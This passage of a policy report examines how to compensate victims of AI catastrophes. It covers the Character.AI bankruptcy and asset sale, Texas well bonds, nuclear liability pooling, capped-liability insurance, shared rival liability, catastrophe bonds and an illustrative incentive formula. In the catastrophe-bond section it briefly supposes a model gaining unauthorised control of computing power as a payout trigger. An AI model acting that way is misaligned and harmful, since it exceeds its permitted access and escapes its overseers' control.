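The nearest real example is Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The bankruptcy did not follow a catastrophe, and by 2026 the company was adapting other developers' open-weight models instead of building its own.

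CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that several families had sued, alleging that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using Character.ai. Megan Garcia's case, which produced the ruling that a chatbot app could be a product, ended in a settlement.

Legal costs contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but the company said its business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million, and that many employees left because they doubted it would survive. Google had already hired away its founders and licensed its technology (McKim, 2026,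 *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). An AI company can lose much of its value this way before anyone files a claim in bankruptcy.

#### The sale and the attorneys general

Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The proceeds go into the bankruptcy estate for creditors, and the buyer does not inherit the lawsuits. The opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash. The LLC had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the LLC's financial backer secret.

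The signed contract required a court order protecting the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before the sale. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks expired at closing, and that the buyer accepted no safety rules for afterwards. An earlier draft left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for.

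By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the Character.AI sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the platform held private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. The attorneys general argued that the company had promised users not to sell their data, and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that state law requires.

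Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says that the buyer is committed to high safety and privacy standards and will not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. The attorneys general had asked for children's chats to be left out, so their objection may well have had an effect. The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

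Removing the chats does not remove what the models learned from them. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the states also asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy such models. A regulator could make a similar request about a model that was dangerous for other reasons, but it would need a law that supported the request.

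#### What claimants can expect

The two sales should bring in at most about $45 million in cash, since only $24.7 million of the winning bid for the platform is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). In August the company was losing $8–9 million a month. At that rate it would lose $21–24 million between filing and the planned closing on 31 December, and it must also pay lawyers and bankers.

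Unless the company has other money, unsecured creditors, including any families whose claims are still unresolved, will probably receive less than half of what they are owed. The families may recover more from liability insurance, if the company had enough, or from another defendant. A bankruptcy does not normally stop a lawsuit against a solvent co-defendant, and Garcia had sued Google as well as Character.AI.

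The case went from filing to auction in less than two months, and the service kept running. If a bankruptcy after an AI catastrophe moved at a similar speed, a court and regulators would have very little time to decide who could safely own the model.

### What bonds changed in Texas

Texas oil and gas producers offer better evidence on whether it helps to make companies set aside money before they cause harm. A producer is supposed to plug its wells when they stop being useful, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Small companies could go bankrupt instead and leave the state to plug the wells. Many had been able to pay a small fee instead of providing a real financial guarantee.

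In the early 2000s the state began requiring every operator to post a bond, generally between $25,000 and $250,000 depending on its number of wells. An outside company issues the bond and promises to pay the state if the operator does not clean up. That company charges a premium and can ask for collateral, or refuse an operator that looks too risky.

The economist Judson Boomhower studied the change in his 2014 working paper *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, which the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2019. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licences, so the rule took effect at different times for otherwise similar companies. This let him compare companies already subject to the rule with companies that were not yet subject to it.

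The working paper found that the requirement pushed about 6% of producers out of the market immediately. These producers were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the companies that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Environmental outcomes, including for groundwater, improved sharply.

This is good evidence that advance security can change conduct as well as pay for damage. The rule's staggered start makes it unlikely that oil prices or a general improvement in the industry explain the result. The result also fits Shavell's theory, since the rule mattered most to companies that had the least to lose.

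Texas's experience with bonds for plugging wells is much weaker evidence about how an AI bond would work. Bond companies knew roughly what it cost to plug a well, and inspectors could see whether someone had done it. Nobody can estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe that way. Production in Texas also moved towards larger companies with better records, but a large AI developer is not necessarily a safer one. A bond requirement that drove out small AI developers could leave large ones still doing the most dangerous work.

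### What to require before the harm

The most useful security would be money that other creditors could not reach, such as a trust reserved for victims. A state cannot change the order of payment in bankruptcy, but it could make a developer fund such a trust as a condition of training or releasing a frontier model.

In the example above, a trust reserving $20 billion of the developer's $150 billion for victims would raise their total by only about $5 billion, because they would have received much of that money anyway. The trust would help far more if the developer had spent or pledged everything else by the time it failed.

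A trust filled with the developer's own money stops the developer's owners from paying that money out to themselves, but it does not increase what they can lose. A bond or insurance policy adds money from a third party, who then has a reason to inspect the developer, though this arrangement creates moral hazard if the inspections reveal little. Several developers might have to pool their coverage to reach a useful amount.

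Lawmakers should also require a parent company to guarantee its AI subsidiary's liabilities. Otherwise, the richest developers could avoid most of the threat by moving their AI work into a subsidiary. A guarantee based on ownership would be harder to escape than the Future of Life Institute's test of day-to-day authority. The same rule should stop a developer from paying its shareholders, or licensing away its main technology, if that would leave it without the required security.

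Finally, each developer needs a plan for who would hold its models if it failed. Large American banks already have to file plans for their own orderly failure. A developer could name a custodian in its plan, set aside enough money for several months of monitoring, and pay key safety staff to stay. The law should require these steps, because a bankrupt company can often reject a private contract.

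Choosing the custodian would be difficult. A rival developer would have the expertise but could profit from studying the weights, while a government agency might want the model for its own use. An independent body would need to hire experts before any emergency. Any custodian should be able to switch the model off and refuse a buyer that could not meet the safety requirements that applied to the original developer. It should also preserve the logs, even if nobody buys the model.

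## A compensation fund or state backstop for AI catastrophes

A bankruptcy court can only distribute what a developer has left. If a disaster costs far more than that, someone else has to pay the victims, and researchers have proposed insurers, investors, rival developers and taxpayers. Two of the main designs borrow from US nuclear accident law. Any design that sets money aside for a company's disasters risks making the company less careful, as California's Wildfire Fund does.

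### What insurers will cover

Insurers wrote most existing business policies without AI in mind, and those policies generally cover AI losses because they contain no exclusion. But more than 60 insurance groups have applied to exclude AI losses, Gregory Allen reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He cites a news report from April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. By August there were 2,369 generative AI exclusions on record and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026).

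Some of the exclusions are very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley's wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its insurance just because the complaint mentions AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Businesses can still often insure against injuries and property damage from a defective AI product, and against data breaches under a separate cyber policy. But an industry chart that CSIS reproduces compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded.

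Insurers have good reasons for caution. They can't see which models a customer uses or how well it controls them. Past losses are a poor guide because they range from C$812 for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Many customers could also suffer losses at the same time, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). An insurer covering 10,000 houses in different cities expects only a few to burn in any year, but a flaw in one popular model could bring claims from 10,000 customers in the same week.

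AI developers can buy very little insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in 2025, well below the $840 million that PG&E had for its 2017 fires. Specialist AI policies for other businesses cover at most $25–50 million. Some developers have considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, but this adds no outside money unless the captive buys cover from other insurers.

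The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because insurers already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming, as one did for hacking. They may well be right about everyday mistakes. However, the hacking insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and the AI insurance market, which now sells $50 million policies, is far from able to cover a $20 billion disaster.

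### How the nuclear industry shares its losses

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a reactor accident in full. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor owners bear all the liability for harm to the public, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law limits what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures.

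| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | The law names no source of money |

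Congress has to consider further help when damage exceeds the liability limit, but victims are not assured of payment above it. Writers on AI often overstate this top layer by calling it a federal guarantee. Damage to the public from Japan's Fukushima accident has exceeded $90 billion, while the American limit for an accident with releases from three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

Payment from the pool could be slow, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. After a $10 billion accident, owners would owe $100 million per reactor, which would take about four years to collect. No American accident has drawn on the pool, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work. The first layer worked well after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million, according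 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

The pool gives an owner little reason to prevent an accident, because the owner of the failed reactor pays the same $100 million as the owner of any other reactor. If a precaution cut the yearly chance of the accident by one percentage point, it would be worth $100 million a year to society, but it would save the owner of a single reactor only $1 million a year in expected payments to the pool. Owners have other reasons to be careful, since they would lose the reactor and its income, and a federal regulator can shut them down. An AI developer might lose much less, because it could withdraw one model and go on selling the rest.

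### Limited liability with compulsory insurance

The fullest adaptation of this system to AI is Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout, a researcher who has since joined a company that insures AI, proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable to the victims, so one disaster could not trigger claims against thousands of businesses that use the model. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

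Trout expects insurers to do much of the safety work. They would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, and a single pool would have good reason to study the risk and inspect its customers. The nuclear insurers' pool does this with its own engineers. Nuclear plant operators also have their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When its warnings to one company went unheeded, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, and so helped bring about the chief executive's dismissal.

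Some evidence also suggests that insurers can price rare disasters. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that in the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious nuclear incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. That proved much closer to the truth than the government's estimate of 1 in 20,000. This is a good precedent for pricing with little data, but developers replace their models within months, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades.

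The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that liability far above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful, because there is a limit to how much safety they can buy. He does not measure that limit. If a $1 trillion disaster were possible, a precaution that cut its yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 billion a year to society, but only $200 million to a developer whose liability was capped at $200 billion. Such precautions very likely remain for frontier models, since many of the most useful ones have yet to be invented.

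In practice, the available insurance would run out long before the cap. OpenAI's reported cover is 0.15% of $200 billion. Developers would therefore have to put up most of the money themselves, probably through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that developers could also lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear companies do, which would give it knowledge that ordinary insurers lack.

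### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a disaster and cannot cover the damage, its rivals should have to pay the rest. He took the idea from the state funds that use surviving insurers' money to pay an insolvent insurer's customers.

A formula would divide the bill according to how risky each rival was, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measures don't capture how careful a developer is, so one that installed better monitoring would owe as much as before. Trout defends crude pricing because it at least discourages companies from doing too much of a dangerous activity. That is useful when companies can choose what to train, but it gives them no reason to prefer the safer of two models of the same size.

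Friedman would normally make the responsible developer spend everything it had before its rivals paid anything. This is the best feature of his design, because the developer's owners lose as much as they would without the fund, and victims receive more. He would consider exceptions, such as when a developer is close to a breakthrough in safety or when its collapse might hand its technology to a less scrupulous buyer. A custodian for the models would deal with the real danger of such a buyer without rescuing the shareholders.

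### A federal backstop

The CSIS paper proposes that the federal government cover losses above those covered by private insurance and an industry pool. It mentions about $500 million for private insurance and low tens of billions for the pool, both close to the nuclear figures. Congress would prepare this backstop but introduce it last, after a national database of AI incidents had made it possible to roughly estimate the likely losses.

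The law would have to define which failures qualify, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them. Insurers and the drug company Merck spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion loss from a 2017 cyberattack. AI disasters could be even harder to classify than nuclear ones. America's nuclear reactors are at known sites and one agency regulates them, but a defective model might cause losses at thousands of businesses under many different regulators.

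Allen says the backstop would cost nothing if the optimists about private insurance are right, because the government would never have to pay. But even in years without a disaster, a free guarantee gives lenders and investors less reason to worry about a developer's safety, because the government has promised to pay for the worst outcomes. Trout and colleagues make a similar criticism of the federal terrorism backstop, which they call a plain subsidy, and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

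They still favour a backstop for AI because the government already provides an implicit one. After a large enough disaster it would have to help the public and might rescue an important industry, and developers may be counting on this. An explicit promise would let the government charge a fee and demand security measures in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous models. The argument is persuasive for protecting victims, but it does not show that the government should protect a developer's shareholders, particularly while customers can turn to other developers.

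### Catastrophe bonds and a superfund

Investors could also bear part of the risk. Reti and Weil propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest from the developer. If a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which goes towards paying for the damage. Waiting for a court judgment would make payouts accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power, could trigger payment sooner, but the payout might not match the harm.

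An independent safety index would raise or lower each developer's interest payments, but the amounts are too small for this to change much. Reti and Weil suppose that five developers each pay $10 million a year, which at 10–14% interest would support only $350–500 million of bonds. Even if a perfect safety score eliminated a developer's payments, it would save $10 million a year, which would not persuade anyone to take a precaution costing $50 million. The market might grow to $3–5 billion, but investors would still depend on someone else to assess the developers.

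A superfund collects money only after the harm. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes that developers and large companies that adopt AI repay what a state spends on recovering from AI-related damage. The proposal is modeled on a Vermont law that charges large producers of greenhouse gases for the state's climate costs. A superfund could help with scattered harm, such as a general rise in cyberattacks, where no victim can identify the responsible AI model. But a developer that had already gone bankrupt could not contribute. The state might also have to divide the bill by market share, in which case a careful developer with many users would owe more than a careless one with few.

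The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who pays before the harm | Who pays after it | Do payments vary with risk? | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson, for nuclear power | Reactor owners, through premiums | Insurers, then all reactor owners | Not in the pool, which charges each reactor equally | The regulator, insurers and the industry's own body |
| Limited liability with compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Insurers or a mutual, up to the cap | Yes, if the insurer can judge the risk | The insurer |
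| Shared liability among developers | Nobody, unless developers form a mutual | The responsible developer, then its rivals | Mostly with size | Rivals, by agreement |
| Layered federal backstop | Insured companies, through premiums | Insurers, then the industry, then taxpayers | In the private layer, but the proposal has no federal fee | Licensed private verifiers |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors put up the money, and developers pay them interest | Investors | Yes, through a safety index | Outside auditors |
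| AI superfund | Nobody | Developers and large users of AI | With each company's share of the harm | Nobody in particular |

The federal design takes the idea of licensed verifiers from Fathom, a nonprofit that paid for the CSIS paper. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. The ban on owning shares removes one conflict of interest, but verifiers would still have a reason to be lenient if they wanted to keep their customers. A regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers to developers itself.

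### How a fund changes the incentive

A formula can show how much care a fund might discourage. It extends Shavell's rule to a fund like California's, and both the formula and the figures are this report's own illustration. If a developer's contributions are the same whatever it does, a precaution is worth this much to it each year:

Δp × [D + q × min(C, H − D, A − D)]

As before, Δp is the cut in the yearly chance of disaster, H is the harm, and A is what the developer can lose. D is the first layer of the harm, which the developer pays without insurance. The fund pays the rest, and q is the chance that a later review finds the developer at fault and makes it repay the fund. C is the cap on that repayment, which also can't exceed what the fund paid or the money the developer has left.

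Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, the precaution cuts its yearly chance by one percentage point, D is $1 billion, q is 0.3 and C is $4 billion. A developer with $50 billion would expect to lose $2.2 billion in a disaster ($1 billion plus 30% of $4 billion), so the precaution is worth $22 million a year to it. Under strict liability without a fund, the precaution would be worth $100 million a year. For a developer with only $2 billion, it would be worth $20 million a year without the fund and $13 million with it.

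| Arrangement | Developer with $50 billion | Developer with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no fund | $100 million | $20 million |
| Fund with the terms above | $22 million | $13 million |
| First layer raised to $5 billion | $62 million | $20 million |
| Chance of a finding of fault raised to 0.8 | $42 million | $18 million |
| No cap on repayment | $37 million | $13 million |
| Contributions fall by half of what the precaution saves the fund | $61 million | $57 million |
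| Contributions fall by all of what it saves the fund | $100 million | $100 million |

The fund weakens incentives most for rich developers, because they have the most to lose without it. A larger first layer restores much of the incentive if shareholders pay for it, but PG&E's customers finance almost all of its first layer. If an AI developer's shareholders paid only $50 million of the $1 billion first layer, the precaution would be worth $12.5 million to the larger company.

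An AI developer's chance of being found at fault could easily be lower than 0.3, since the developer holds most of the evidence. Lawmakers could raise that chance by requiring the developer to prove that it was careful, and by treating missing logs as a failure to prove it. If the developer had to repay everything regardless of fault, the fund would only be lending it money, and the larger developer's incentive would return to $100 million.

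The formula also assumes that the precaution doesn't affect the review. Suppose the precaution cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, and reviewers would always blame a developer that skipped it and never blame one that took it. The larger developer would then expect to lose $100 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it, so the precaution would be worth $90 million a year. A fund with a fault review can therefore encourage familiar precautions, such as isolating test computers, and still discourage developers from looking for new ones.

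Risk-based contributions can make the smaller developer more careful than liability alone would, because they charge it every year for the risk of harm it could not pay for afterwards. In the example, the precaution cuts the fund's expected costs by $87 million a year if the smaller developer takes it, and by $78 million if the larger one does. For contributions to reflect this, the fund has to know that a developer has taken the precaution and roughly how much it saves.

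*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests how a government insurer might set such a fee. Developers and independent experts would estimate the chance of various disasters, and the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be surprisingly common, which in theory rewards honesty. The government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, but rivals would still have a reason to exaggerate its risk. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. A fund could begin more modestly, with a charge based on size and discounts for safeguards that its inspectors had checked.

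### Whether rivals would watch each other

Supporters of pooling hope that developers will monitor one another if they have to share losses. Suppose that, under Friedman's design, the developer with $2 billion causes the $10 billion disaster and four rivals split the remaining $8 billion. The precaution is then worth $20 million a year to the developer and $20 million to each rival. Together they have a reason to spend the full $100 million, although a rival that paid for an inspection by itself would get only a fifth of the benefit. The rivals would not have this reason to monitor the developer with $50 billion, because it could pay for the disaster itself.

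Competitors would also find it awkward to monitor each other. When the nuclear industry set up its inspection body after Three Mile Island, most operators were local monopolies and could share information without losing customers. An AI developer that let a rival examine its training methods might lose its lead. A mutual's own inspectors could keep such methods secret better than rivals could.

Developers that meet to agree on safety could also agree to keep out smaller companies or hold back cheaper products. Friedman proposes an exemption from competition law to remove doubts about whether genuine safety agreements are legal. It should cover incident reports, audits and safety methods, but not prices or market shares. Trout notes that federal law already shields insurers from much competition law, though a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer as a member.

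If contributions to a pooled fund ignore risk, careful developers subsidise careless ones, as Edison's shareholders do when they help pay for PG&E's fires. Careful developers would therefore tend to stay out of a voluntary pool. Compulsory membership would keep them in, but only risk-based contributions would remove the subsidy.

A shared debt could also make a public rescue more likely. Reti and Weil expect a severe AI disaster to lower the value of AI companies generally, so rivals would have to pay just when they were least able to. If the bill threatened to bankrupt several developers at once, the government would find it much harder to let them fail than to let one fail. A pool therefore needs a firm limit on what each innocent rival owes, and proof that each can pay. Federal regulations (eCFR) require nuclear operators to provide such proof every year, for example with a bond or letter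 of credit. If an operator fails to pay, the regulator can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property, and suspend its licence.

### What to copy from the Wildfire Fund

Like the Wildfire Fund, an AI fund should collect money from several companies' shareholders before a disaster. A $20 billion fund would cost five developers $400 million a year each for ten years. The largest developers could afford this, since Anthropic takes in more than $400 million every month. If a disaster came before the fund was full, guaranteed payments from developers, like those in the nuclear pool, could cover part of the gap.

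An AI fund should also pay victims before the dispute over fault is resolved. In California, the utility pays victims and the Wildfire Fund reimburses it. An AI fund should instead pay victims directly and take over their claims against the developer, because the developer might be insolvent, and money paid to it could end up with its other creditors. The Wildfire Fund's right to repayment ranks behind the utility's lenders. An AI fund should require collateral in advance to avoid ranking behind the developer's lenders.

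The developer's shareholders should pay for the first layer of losses, and that layer should grow with the company's assets. Lawmakers should reject California's fixed contributions and its customer-financed first layer. A safety certificate should not create a presumption that the developer acted with care as long as the developer controls most of the evidence.

The cap on repayment also suits AI developers poorly, because customers of a failed developer could switch to a rival. A better model is the fund that California's utilities turned down in 2019, which would only have lent them money. The AI developer responsible for a catastrophe should repay the fund until its assets run out. Any remaining loss should fall first on its rivals and then on the state.

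Lawmakers also need to decide in advance how to divide the money if it runs short, as California's original fund may. They could follow the nuclear law, which requires a federal court to approve a plan for dividing the money before payments pass 15% of the total. Such a plan would matter after an AI-assisted epidemic, when some victims might fall ill long after others had claimed. A separate account for later disasters, like the one California added in 2025, would keep the first catastrophe from using up the money for the second.
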